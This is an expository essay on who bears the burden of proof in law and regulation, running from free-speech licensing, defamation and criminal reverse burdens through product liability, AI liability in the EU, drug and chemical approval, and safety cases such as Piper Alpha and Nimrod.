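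In *FW/PBS, Inc. v. City of Dallas*, Justice Brennan and two other justices would have kept all three *Freedman* safeguards. They relied on a 1988 decision that required the state to license professional fundraisers promptly or go to court, even though the fundraisers' whole livelihoods had also been at stake. Justice White, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist, thought *Freedman* did not apply to the Dallas scheme at all.

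O'Connor's point about incentives explains why the applicant can be left to start the lawsuit, but not why he should lose if the judge is unsure, since a determined applicant can have thin evidence too. Her other reason does more to justify putting that risk on him. Whether a building has passed a fire inspection is usually easy to establish, so judges will seldom be left in doubt.

Chicago required a permit for any event of more than 50 people in its parks. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), campaigners for legal marijuana, who had received some permits and been refused others, argued that the city should have to go to court each time it refused one. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument, in an opinion by Justice Scalia, because none of the 13 grounds for refusal concerned what a speaker might say. The grounds included unpaid damage from an earlier event and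 a prior booking for the same spot, and they applied to all events, including picnics and soccer games.

A city can still misuse such a scheme by waiving the rules for groups it likes. Scalia answered that the grounds for refusal must be reasonably specific, that applicants must be able to challenge a refusal in court, and that courts can deal with a pattern of favoritism if one appears. In practice, a group that was refused must show that the pattern exists.

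A license to release an AI model might resemble a film license or a park permit, if it counts as a prior restraint at all.

### When the accused must prove that speech is lawful

Brennan's argument in *Speiser* also applies to punishment after publication. In 1996 Congress banned images that appeared to show minors in sexually explicit conduct, even if the makers had used only adult actors or a computer. A distributor could avoid conviction by proving that the people in the images were adults and that he had not promoted the images as showing minors. The government defended the ban partly by arguing that computer images were becoming so realistic that prosecutors might be unable to prove that a picture showed a real child.

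In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down this part of the law. Justice Kennedy wrote that making a defendant prove that his speech is lawful raises serious constitutional difficulties. Someone who did not make a film may be unable to find the actors or even show that they exist. If government experts cannot tell whether an image shows a real child, an innocent owner will find it at least as hard. Justice Cardozo reasoned similarly in *Morrison v. California*, where the farmer accused of conspiracy knew no more about his tenant's ancestry than the prosecutors did.

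The Court did not decide whether Congress could ever impose such a burden, because the defense in the 1996 law was too narrow in any case. It did not cover people who merely possessed the images or who had made them without actors. Justice Thomas suggested that a ban with a fuller defense might be valid if real offenders began to escape conviction by claiming that their images were computer-generated. Congress passed a revised law in 2003 that still places the burden on the defendant, who can escape some of the charges by proving that no real child was involved.

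### Defamation

In a defamation case, the court must also consider the harm a false statement would do to a person's reputation. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* published articles that linked Maurice Hepps, whose company franchised a chain of convenience stores, to organized crime. Pennsylvania law traditionally presumed that a defamatory statement was false, so the newspaper had to prove it true. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the Supreme Court held five to four that a private person who sues a newspaper over a matter of public concern must prove that the statement was false.

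O'Connor, who wrote the opinion, considered cases where the evidence cannot settle whether a statement is true. If the newspaper had the burden of proof, it would have to pay damages for some true statements, which she thought would discourage newspapers from printing the truth. She preferred to put the burden on the claimant, even though some people would then get nothing for false statements.

Justice Stevens thought that requiring libel plaintiffs to prove falsity gave too much help to malicious writers. Records disappear and witnesses forget, so an honorable person may be unable to disprove gossip about old events, and a libeler could choose such a story for that reason. Hepps, the plaintiff, already had to show that the newspaper was at fault, so Stevens argued that also requiring him to prove falsity would mainly protect publishers who had been careless or worse.

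English law still makes the publisher prove that a defamatory statement is substantially true, on the balance of probabilities. When the American historian Deborah Lipstadt called David Irving a Holocaust denier who distorted evidence, he sued her and Penguin Books in London. Lipstadt and Penguin won in 2000, after the historian Richard Evans and his assistants spent about two years checking Irving's work against its sources. In the United States, Irving would have had to prove that Lipstadt's statements about him were false.

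English libel law requires the publisher to prove that an accusation is true. This spares an innocent person from having to prove that he never took a bribe, and the publisher ought to have had some evidence before printing the accusation. But a publisher may know that the facts are true and still lack admissible evidence, for example because a source will not testify, as Lord Keith observed in *Derbyshire County Council v Times Newspapers* (1993). The House of Lords held in that case that local authorities could not sue for libel, partly because such suits could deter legitimate criticism.

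Parliament has since reduced the publisher's risk but left the publisher with the burden of proving truth. Under the Defamation Act 2013, the claimant must first show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. A publisher can also defend a story it cannot prove true, even one that turns out to be false, by proving that the story concerned a matter of public interest and that the publisher reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest.

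## When a defendant must prove that it was not at fault

A publisher who loses a libel case has to pay damages, but a criminal defendant who has to prove that he was not at fault can go to prison even though the jurors doubt that he is guilty. Courts in the United States, Canada and Britain have therefore had to decide when a legislature may impose this reverse burden.

### Limits on reverse burdens

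In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of a 12-year-old boy accused of stealing $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The New York judge conceded that the evidence might not prove the theft beyond a reasonable doubt, but state law let him decide juvenile cases on a preponderance of the evidence. The boy faced up to six years in a training school. The Court reversed the judge's finding and held that the state must prove beyond a reasonable doubt every fact necessary to constitute the crime.

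Legislators still choose which facts those are. Gordon Patterson saw his estranged wife half undressed with another man and shot him dead. New York defined murder as killing someone intentionally, but reduced it to manslaughter if the defendant proved that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance. Patterson failed to persuade the jury that he had. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Court upheld his murder conviction by five to three. Justice White reasoned that the state had proved everything in its definition of murder and need not have offered the defence at all. If states had to disprove every such defence, they might abolish some.

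Justice Powell objected in dissent that a state could then define murder as merely causing a death and make the accused prove that he had not meant to kill. White answered that the Constitution limits how far a state may go, but he said little about what those limits are.

Canadian judges ask whether the state can justify the burden, however the legislature has worded it. Police found David Oakes with eight small vials of hashish oil and about $620 in cash. He said that the oil was for his own use and that the money came from a workers' compensation check. Once a judge found that he possessed the drug, the law presumed that he meant to sell it, and he faced up to life imprisonment unless he proved otherwise. In *R v Oakes* (1986), Canada's Supreme Court held that a law limiting a constitutional right must serve a pressing and substantial aim. It must also be rationally connected to that aim,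 limit the right as little as possible, and do no damage out of proportion to the benefit. The court held that fighting the drug trade was important enough, but that the presumption was not rationally connected to that aim, because having a tiny amount of a drug does not suggest that someone deals in it.

British judges apply a similar proportionality test. They call the burden of persuasion a "legal burden" and the burden of production an "evidential burden". In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the House of Lords decided two appeals together and reached a different result in each. *Evidential or legal burdens on the defence* (2004), a post on a New Zealand law blog, quotes Lord Bingham's view that no rule of thumb can settle such cases. Judges must consider, among other things, what is at stake, whether the defendant has a real opportunity to disprove what the law presumes, and how hard the prosecutor's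 task would otherwise be.

One appeal concerned a man accused of belonging to a banned organization. He had a defence if he proved that the group was not banned when he last joined it and that he had taken no part in its activities since the ban. Bingham thought the second point would be nearly impossible to prove, because terrorist groups keep no minutes and other members were unlikely to testify. A defendant who failed to prove it could be imprisoned for up to ten years for conduct that was lawful at the time. By three to two, the judges therefore read the statute as imposing only a burden of production, so once he produced evidence for his defence, the prosecution had to disprove it.

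The other appeal concerned a man police found drunk in his car. According to the LCCSA, an association of London criminal lawyers, an expert estimated that he would have been over the limit until about 11.40 the next morning. He had a defence if he proved that there was no likelihood of his driving before then. The judges left the burden of persuasion on him because he was much better placed than the prosecution to explain what he had intended to do.

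### What an employer must prove

British employers must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their work does not endanger their employees or anyone else. Under Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer accused of breaking this duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did.

*R v Chargot* (2008) settled what the prosecution must prove before the defendant has to prove anything. A worker named Riley died on a farm when his dumper truck overturned and buried him under its load. Nobody saw the accident, and investigators never established its cause. A note by the law firm CMS, also titled *R v Chargot*, reports that Riley was not wearing a seat belt and that there had been no training, safety helmets or risk assessments. A jury convicted two companies and a director, and the judge fined the director £75,000. The defendants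 argued that the prosecution had to identify and prove exactly what they had done wrong. The House of Lords disagreed, because the Act requires employers to achieve a result. The prosecution has to prove only that they did not achieve it, and when someone is hurt at work, the accident itself will often be enough to prove that.

But the risk must be more than trivial or fanciful. Lord Hope, who gave the leading speech, cited a case in which the Court of Appeal had set aside a headmaster's conviction. One of his pupils had fallen on a playground step, and the court found no evidence that the school had exposed the child to a real risk.

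The prosecution has to prove little else, as *R v EGS Ltd* (2009) shows. A nine-year-old boy leant through a 16-centimeter gap beside an electric gate and pressed the exit button on the back of the pillar. The gate opened and crushed him. The trial judge stopped the case against the company that had installed the gate's electrical parts, because he thought that the risk was not foreseeable and that nothing connected the company's conduct to the accident. The Court of Appeal held that the prosecution did not have to prove foreseeability or that connection. The company had a case to answer because a child could reach the button from outside.

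The company could still try to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable. It had some evidence, since the head of a large supplier testified that installers commonly put the button there. A government inspector thought the button should have been at least 85 centimeters from the gate or pillar.

"Reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Moving a button takes very little money or effort, so even a small risk of a child's death would probably justify it.

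Suppose the jurors think there is a 60% chance that an employer could reasonably have done more. They must convict, because the employer has not shown that it probably did all it reasonably could. If section 40 imposed only a burden of production, they would have to acquit, because a 60% chance is not proof beyond reasonable doubt.

### Why employers carry this burden

*Don't mention rights* (2008), another post on the New Zealand blog, quotes a passage from *Chargot* in which Lord Hope compared employers to traders. In 2001 the House of Lords had refused to place the burden of persuasion on people caught carrying drugs, because a courier may not know what is in his bag. In 2003 it accepted a similar burden for dealers in counterfeit goods, who can be expected to take some care over where their stock comes from. Hope thought employers could likewise be expected to accept their duties and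 have the means to fulfil them.

He also approved most of the Court of Appeal's reasons in *R v Davies* (2002), a case about a subcontractor crushed by a reversing digger. The court had reasoned that people who run a business have chosen to enter a regulated activity, usually for profit, and that they know what they did and why. In a complicated case, the defendant may be the only one with the relevant expertise. A minister, Harold Walker, had made the related point in Hansard (1975), the record of parliamentary debates, that defendants would already have considered, as part of their duty, what precautions were practicable.

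This largely satisfies the test in *Morrison v. California*, since a death at work calls for an explanation in a way that farming does not. The employer's burden is also manageable, because it can prove that nothing more was "reasonably practicable" without ruling out every imaginable precaution. Prosecutors usually tell the jury which further steps they think the employer should have taken, and experts for both sides then argue about those steps.

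In the Court of Appeal case *R v AH Ltd* (2021), a lawyer for a nursing home company used this practice to argue that the reverse burden was unnecessary. A resident had died after scalding water entered her bath. The lawyer said that the safety regulator had ample powers to investigate, as the volume of evidence in the case showed, and that the prosecution could therefore prove what the company should have done. He added that prosecutors still have to prove dangerous driving, even though more than 160,000 people were injured on British roads in 2018. The company's director could also go to prison for up to two years, whereas the court in *Davies* had relied partly on the fact that the defendant did not face imprisonment.

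The judges did not answer most of these points. They held that *Chargot* bound them, and that the House of Lords knew about the prison terms when it approved the burden.

The argument about prison is the hardest to dismiss. South Africa's Constitutional Court observed in *State v Coetzee* (1997) that the more serious the crime, the more important the protections of the accused become. Many people would accept fining a company that may have been careful enough in exchange for safer workplaces, but imprisoning a director who may be innocent is much harder to accept.

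| Case | What the state proved first | What the defendant had to prove | Did the burden of persuasion stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Oakes* | He possessed the drug | He did not intend to sell it | No |
| *Sheldrake*, terrorism appeal | He belonged to a banned group | He took no part in it after the ban | No |
| *Sheldrake*, driving appeal | He was drunk in charge of a car | He was not likely to drive while over the limit | Yes |
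| *Chargot* | Work exposed people to a real risk | Doing more was not reasonably practicable | Yes |

### When the victim cannot prove who caused the injury

A defendant who loses a civil case does not go to prison, so judges have shifted the burden of proof to defendants more freely than in criminal cases, mostly to help people who have clearly been wronged but cannot prove who wronged them.

Charles Summers was hunting quail with two other men when both carelessly fired their shotguns in his direction, and a pellet hit his eye. Nobody could tell whose it was. The ordinary rule required Summers to show that a particular man had more likely than not fired the pellet. The chance was one half for each man, so he would have lost against both. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), California's Supreme Court held that each hunter had to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could do so, and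 both were liable.

The court's stronger reason was that both hunters had been careless, so Summers, who had done nothing wrong, should not be the one to suffer from the lack of evidence. The court also argued that defendants are usually better placed to know who caused the injury, but these two probably knew no more than Summers did.

Judith Sindell's case was harder because about 200 companies could have been responsible. Her mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell blamed it for a tumor she developed. She could not find out which company had made her mother's pills, and she had sued only a few of the companies, so the one that made them might not be among the defendants. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court ruled four to three that she could sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would pay in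 proportion to its share of the market unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. One company had already got out of the case by showing that it had not made DES until after Sindell was born.

The rule works better over many cases than in a single case, where it makes little sense because a company with 20% of the market probably did not make the pills. If 1,000 women have each suffered $100,000 of damage, the company made the pills in about 200 of their cases and so caused about $20 million of harm. If it pays each woman 20% of her loss, it also pays $20 million. This match depends on reliable sales figures and on every company's product being about equally dangerous. American courts have seldom applied the rule to other products.

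In other cases the manufacturer is known, and the dispute is about whether the product's design was bad. Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on a slope when it began to tip. He jumped off, and falling lumber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had outriggers, extra supports that keep a machine steady. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court held that an injured person can challenge a design in two ways. He can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or he can show that the design caused his injury, in which case the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This means weighing the likelihood and seriousness of the danger against the cost and drawbacks of a safer design.

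The court gave the manufacturer this burden because most of the evidence is technical and held by the manufacturer. The burden resembles the British employer's, except that here the claimant must first prove that the design caused his injury. Most American states have not followed *Barker* and usually expect the claimant to show that a reasonable safer design was available.

### The European rules on defective products

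The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, leaves the basic burden of proof on the injured person but makes it lighter. It covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 makes it apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, including those first sold on the 9th.

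Under Article 10, the claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose a woman ends up in the hospital after the software in her insulin pump gives her too large a dose. She has no access to the code or the maker's test results. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, Article 9 lets her ask the court to order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, can keep trade secrets confidential, and can require the maker to present the evidence in an easily understood form.

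The court must presume that the pump was defective in any of three situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- she shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- she shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.

Once she has established a defect, the court must also presume that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.

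Even after disclosure, proof can be excessively difficult, for example because nobody can explain why a complex AI system produced a particular result. The claimant then need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, and the court must presume it. This should make proof easier in Germany, where judges normally have to be fully convinced of a fact. It may add little in countries where claimants only ever have to show that something is more likely than not.

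The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It could produce the missing test records to show that the pump met the required level of safety, or bring medical evidence that something else caused the collapse. It can also escape liability for a real defect by proving that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Member states may remove this last defence in some circumstances, so national laws will differ. The company can normally also avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but this defence does not cover software still under its control, including later updates.

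The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case because manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person" (quoted in the National Law Review). The EU's highest court had already moved in this direction in 2015, when it allowed judges to treat a pacemaker as defective because others in the same group failed unusually often, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty (Mondaq, *Defective by design*).

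The directive helps claimants less when someone misuses an AI model. A criminal's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes. But if a model helped a criminal write malicious software, the claimant would first have to establish that the model was defective, and the directive does not specifically address whether it would be. Its presumptions about malfunctions would hardly help her, because the model would have worked as the criminal wanted.

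In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on carelessness, including claims against businesses that use AI systems they did not make. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, it would have included common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof. If a claimant showed that the defendant had broken a relevant duty of care and that this had probably influenced what the AI system did, the court could have presumed that the breach caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement. The burden of proof in such claims therefore still depends on national law. This matters, for example, to someone who loses a job offer because of a biased hiring system, since the Product Liability Directive covers only death, injury, and damage to property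 or data.

### Harm too large to pay for

Requiring a company to prove in an injury claim that it was not at fault can make it careful only if it expects to pay for the harm it causes. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare advanced AI to nuclear power because accidents with either could cause more damage than the whole industry could pay for.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion releases a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so even if it is certain to be held liable, its expected payment is 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million. A $100 million precaution that removed the danger would be an excellent investment for society but a bad one for the company's shareholders. If victims could win half their cases under the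 ordinary burden of proof and all of them under a reverse burden, reversing the burden would raise the expected payment from $5 million to $10 million, but the company would still save money by skipping the precaution.

Compulsory insurance would help, since insurers might demand precautions before they covered the company, but insurers can run out of money too. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability at the amount of insurance available to it. Kierans and her co-authors note that this gets some money to victims quickly but doesn't limit the damage an accident can do. They suggest offering AI developers a similar cap to encourage them to seek federal certification. A cap would leave more of the harm uncompensated, though, so the certifying body would have to be strict enough to make up for it.

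Section 40 depends less on an injury, because the crime is exposing people to a risk. In principle, a British prosecutor can charge an employer before anyone is hurt, but Lord Hope said that the prosecutor would then have to identify the risk and prove how the employer had failed in its duty. That is difficult when the danger is new and has not yet caused an accident. The prosecutor also still has to find the risk, whereas a company that needs approval before it can sell a product has to bring the evidence to the regulator first.

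## Makers who must prove safety before sale

Under a premarket approval rule, nobody may sell a product until an authority accepts the maker's evidence. American law has such rules for drugs and food additives, but from 1976 to 2016 it let companies sell most industrial chemicals unless the government could show they were dangerous.

### Drugs

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, without checking whether the solvent was poisonous. The solvent killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law had required the company to test the mixture. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol.

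In 1938 Congress required the maker of a new drug to send the FDA full reports of its safety tests. The FDA had to refuse the drug if the tests did not show that it was safe, so unclear evidence counted against the maker. But if the FDA did not refuse the application within 60 days, or up to 180 if it extended the period, the application took effect automatically and the maker could sell the drug.

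Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, faced this deadline when she received an application for the sedative thalidomide in September 1960. She thought the safety data were poor, so she repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which reset the deadline. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but few in the United States.

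Since the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, a drug cannot be sold until the FDA explicitly approves it, so it stays off the market if the FDA does nothing. The amendments also require the maker to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The law defines this as adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect claimed on its label. The effectiveness requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

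A drug maker first runs laboratory and animal tests, then sends the results to the FDA with a plan for human trials. If the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, the trials can start. The maker typically gives the drug to 20 to 80 people to look for obvious dangers, then to as many as several hundred patients, and finally to between several hundred and several thousand. The application for approval must report all these studies and describe the drug's ingredients, manufacture and proposed label. The FDA has traditionally expected two convincing trials of effectiveness, but since 1997 the law has let it accept one if other evidence confirms the result.

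Without a duty to report every study, makers who bear the burden of proof would present only favorable evidence. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 studies positive, and the companies had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought nearly every trial had succeeded.

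The maker has to show that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the uses on the label, not that it is harmless, because no drug is. The FDA can therefore approve a cancer drug with side effects it would not accept in a cold remedy. The evidence about rare harms is also limited. For drugs that people take for a long time, international guidelines suggest testing about 1,500 people in total. By the rule of three, if none of them suffers a particular harm, the upper bound on its rate is still 0.2%, or 2,000 cases in a million patients.

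A drug's harmful effect can go unnoticed, even if it is large, when the illness it causes is already common. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 after a trial of about 2,600 people. Those who took the drug had roughly twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those who took a placebo.

### Food additives

Since 1958, a company that wants to use a new food additive has had to petition the FDA and wait for a regulation that allows it. Federal regulations define safety as "a reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that the substance is not harmful in its intended use, and state that present knowledge does not allow anyone to establish with complete certainty that any substance is absolutely harmless. The man in Cummings's survey who wanted proof that an additive was safe was therefore asking for more than the law requires.

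Congress made one exception, the Delaney clause, which forbids the FDA from approving an additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk.

A company does not have to file a petition before using a substance that experts generally recognize as safe, such as vinegar. Under the regulation *Eligibility for classification as generally recognized as safe (GRAS)*, only the views of qualified experts count, and it must be common knowledge among the relevant scientists that the substance is reasonably certain to be safe. The experts can base their views on scientific evidence or, if people ate the substance before 1958, on experience from its common use in food.

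The exemption weakens the rule because the FDA has let companies decide for themselves whether it applies, without telling the agency. Thomas Neltner and colleagues estimated in 2011 that companies had done this for about 1,000 substances. In 2013 they examined 451 decisions that companies had reported voluntarily. An employee of the company made 22% of them, an employee of a consulting firm the company chose made 13%, and a panel picked by the company or its consultant made the rest. The companies that had to prove safety were therefore also choosing who judged the proof, though this doesn't show that any of the substances was harmful. In March 2025 the US health secretary told the FDA to explore ending companies' ability to exempt substances without telling the agency.

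Experience from common use can also mislead. Americans ate partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, for decades before the FDA decided in 2015 that experts no longer generally recognized them as safe. The agency had cited an estimate that removing them could prevent up to 7,000 deaths from heart disease a year. Because heart disease is common, these deaths did not stand out, and decades of use looked like evidence of safety, as with Vioxx.

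### When the agency must prove the danger

Benzene, an ingredient of motor fuel and many solvents, causes leukemia in people who breathe a lot of it. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the permitted concentration in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA relied on its policy for all carcinogens, which was to presume that no level was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go. It had not found that exposure to 10 parts per million had ever caused leukemia.

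The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit in 1980 in the Benzene case, though no opinion had a majority. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, held that a workplace is unsafe only if it poses a significant risk, and that OSHA had to find such a risk rather than make industry prove that a safe level existed. Three of the four added that OSHA had to show that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk. They relied on the general rule that whoever proposes a regulation must justify it, the same rule under which the miner Andrew Ondecko later lost his benefits. Congress had made industry prove safety in some other laws on toxic substances, so they inferred that it had chosen not to do so here.

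Stevens tried to keep this burden manageable. OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. It could also decide, within reason, which risks were significant. He thought a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor significant. Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that workers would now bear the risk while scientists remained uncertain.

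Industry witnesses had testified that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, or about one death per 2,000 workers over a 45-year career. OSHA later estimated that a career at the old limit of 10 parts per million would cause about 95 leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many workers were exposed to much less than the old limit. But OSHA's estimate was far above the level Stevens had suggested, and in 1987 the agency again adopted the limit of 1 part per million. OSHA was able to meet the burden of proof, but workers waited nine years for the lower limit.

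### American chemicals law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put most of the burden of proof on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Companies could keep selling the roughly 62,000 industrial chemicals already in use when the EPA began its reviews. To order tests of a chemical, the EPA had to find that existing data were insufficient and either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment might be substantially exposed. The agency therefore often needed evidence of a risk before it could get better evidence. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2009), testimony to Congress from its audit office, reported that an order for tests could take two to ten years and that the EPA had required tests for only about 200 chemicals.

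A company had to notify the EPA of a new chemical and send any test data it had. It could start selling the chemical after 90 days if the EPA raised no objection, according to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished and What Comes Next*. Stephenson told Congress that 85% of the notices contained no health or safety test data, and that the EPA usually estimated the risk by comparing the chemical with others of similar structure. Companies also had to report any data that suggested a substantial risk, so a company that ran no tests had nothing to report.

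In 1989, after ten years of work and a review of more than 100 studies, the EPA decided to phase out nearly all products containing asbestos, which causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. This was its most ambitious attempt to restrict an existing chemical. The agency estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method of calculation, and cost $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

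The court did not doubt that asbestos was dangerous. But Judge Smith (1991) pointed out that the law required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. A ban is the most burdensome measure, so the EPA had to show that no milder measure, such as warning labels or limits on use, would protect people adequately. This meant working out the costs and benefits of each option on a short list, but the EPA had only compared a complete ban with taking no further action.

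Smith also objected to the EPA's figures. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives, at $43 million to $76 million each. The EPA had counted lives saved only until 2000, and it replied that the ban would save more after that. This was probably true, since asbestos diseases take decades to appear, but Smith would not let the agency justify a huge cost with benefits it had chosen not to estimate. The EPA also had not considered the dangers of substitutes, some of which also cause cancer, so it could not show that the ban would make workplaces safer.

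The EPA could have done the missing calculations and tried again, but it didn't. McLean (2019), in *Three Years After*, reports that it issued no further final rule restricting an existing chemical under this power until 2019. By 2013 it had restricted five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals out of tens of thousands, according to *Chemical Regulation*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. This tells us little about how many were dangerous, because the EPA had reviewed so few. In 1994 the GAO put the share at about 2% of the original 62,000. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the law a dead letter.

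In 2016 Congress amended the law so that the EPA no longer has to prove that it has chosen the least burdensome measure, and must ignore costs when it decides whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. The agency must also now make an affirmative finding about a new chemical's safety before the company can sell it, as EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act* explains. If the agency has too little information to judge the risk, it must restrict or prohibit the chemical until it knows more, so missing data now count against the maker.

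Chemical makers complain that this change has brought long delays. In an August 2026 survey by their trade association, SOCMA (2026), more than 60% of respondents said that reviews took over a year, and 70% had canceled projects because of regulatory delays. The association was lobbying for changes to the law, and companies with complaints may have been more likely to answer. But if reviews delay replacements for hazardous chemicals, as the association claims, people could be exposed to the older products for longer. That same month, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

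The EPA still has to prove its case against existing chemicals. In 2024 it restricted methylene chloride, a solvent that has killed people who used it to strip paint. In September 2026 the court that had overturned the asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings* overturned this rule too, finding errors of law and a lack of substantial evidence. *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (National Law Review, 2026) called the decision the most influential on the Toxic Substances Control Act since *Corrosion Proof Fittings*.

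### "No data, no market"

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007 and applies to old chemicals as well as new ones. Anyone who makes or imports at least one metric ton of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit data on its hazards. Companies must submit more data as the quantity rises, and above ten tons they must also assess whether people can use the substance safely. An article of the law, headed "No data, no market", forbids the sale of unregistered substances.

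Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, so Europe has obtained far more data than the EPA did with its test rules. But in 2018 the European Chemicals Agency examined 286 files closely and found important safety information missing from 211 (74%). It had picked files it suspected had gaps, so the proportion across all files was probably lower. The same year, German government scientists reported that about a third of the files they screened on high-volume chemicals failed at least one of the requirements they checked.

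A company with a poor file could usually keep selling. The agency at first checked mainly whether the file was complete, often by computer, and then issued a registration number. If a closer look revealed gaps, the agency asked for the missing studies by a deadline that could be years away, and the substance stayed on the market in the meantime. Requiring companies to produce evidence does little if officials seldom read it, and the law originally required the agency to examine only 5% of files this closely. The European Commission raised the share to 20% in 2020.

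REACH also divides the burden of persuasion. Authorities who want to restrict a substance generally have to show that its risk is unacceptable. But once they put an especially hazardous substance on a special list, a company needs permission for each use. To get it, the company must show that it can control the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

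### Safety cases

A drug company can test a drug on thousands of patients before selling it, but an oil company cannot run a similar trial to measure how often its platforms explode. British regulators therefore ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The idea came from the nuclear industry, and in 1984 Britain began to require something similar from the most hazardous chemical plants. Safety cases became widely known after a disaster in the North Sea.

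On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform started a pump without knowing that others had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Leaking gas exploded, and 167 people died. Until then, the government had mostly written detailed rules for platforms and sent inspectors to check whether operators followed them. An inspector had visited Piper Alpha in June and found little wrong. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, thought such inspections were too superficial to test whether a platform was safe.

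On Cullen's recommendation, Britain introduced rules in 1992 that require the operator to make a safety case for its own platform. The operator has to identify what could cause a major accident, estimate how likely and how serious each accident would be, and describe its precautions. It must then show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, the same standard that British employers have to meet. The platform cannot operate unless the regulator accepts the safety case. These rules suit unusual designs, which no general rulebook could anticipate. They also give the work to the people who know the platform best, although those people have an interest in concluding that it is safe.

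Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, just after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and the company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*. When BAE handed over the safety case, about 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" and 30% had no classification.

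In *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry report, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case assumed what it was meant to prove. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, he also found that the work became a "tick box" exercise. In a later speech at an offshore industry conference, *Piper 25*, he said the work had "produced a large amount of paper which said that the aircraft was safe".

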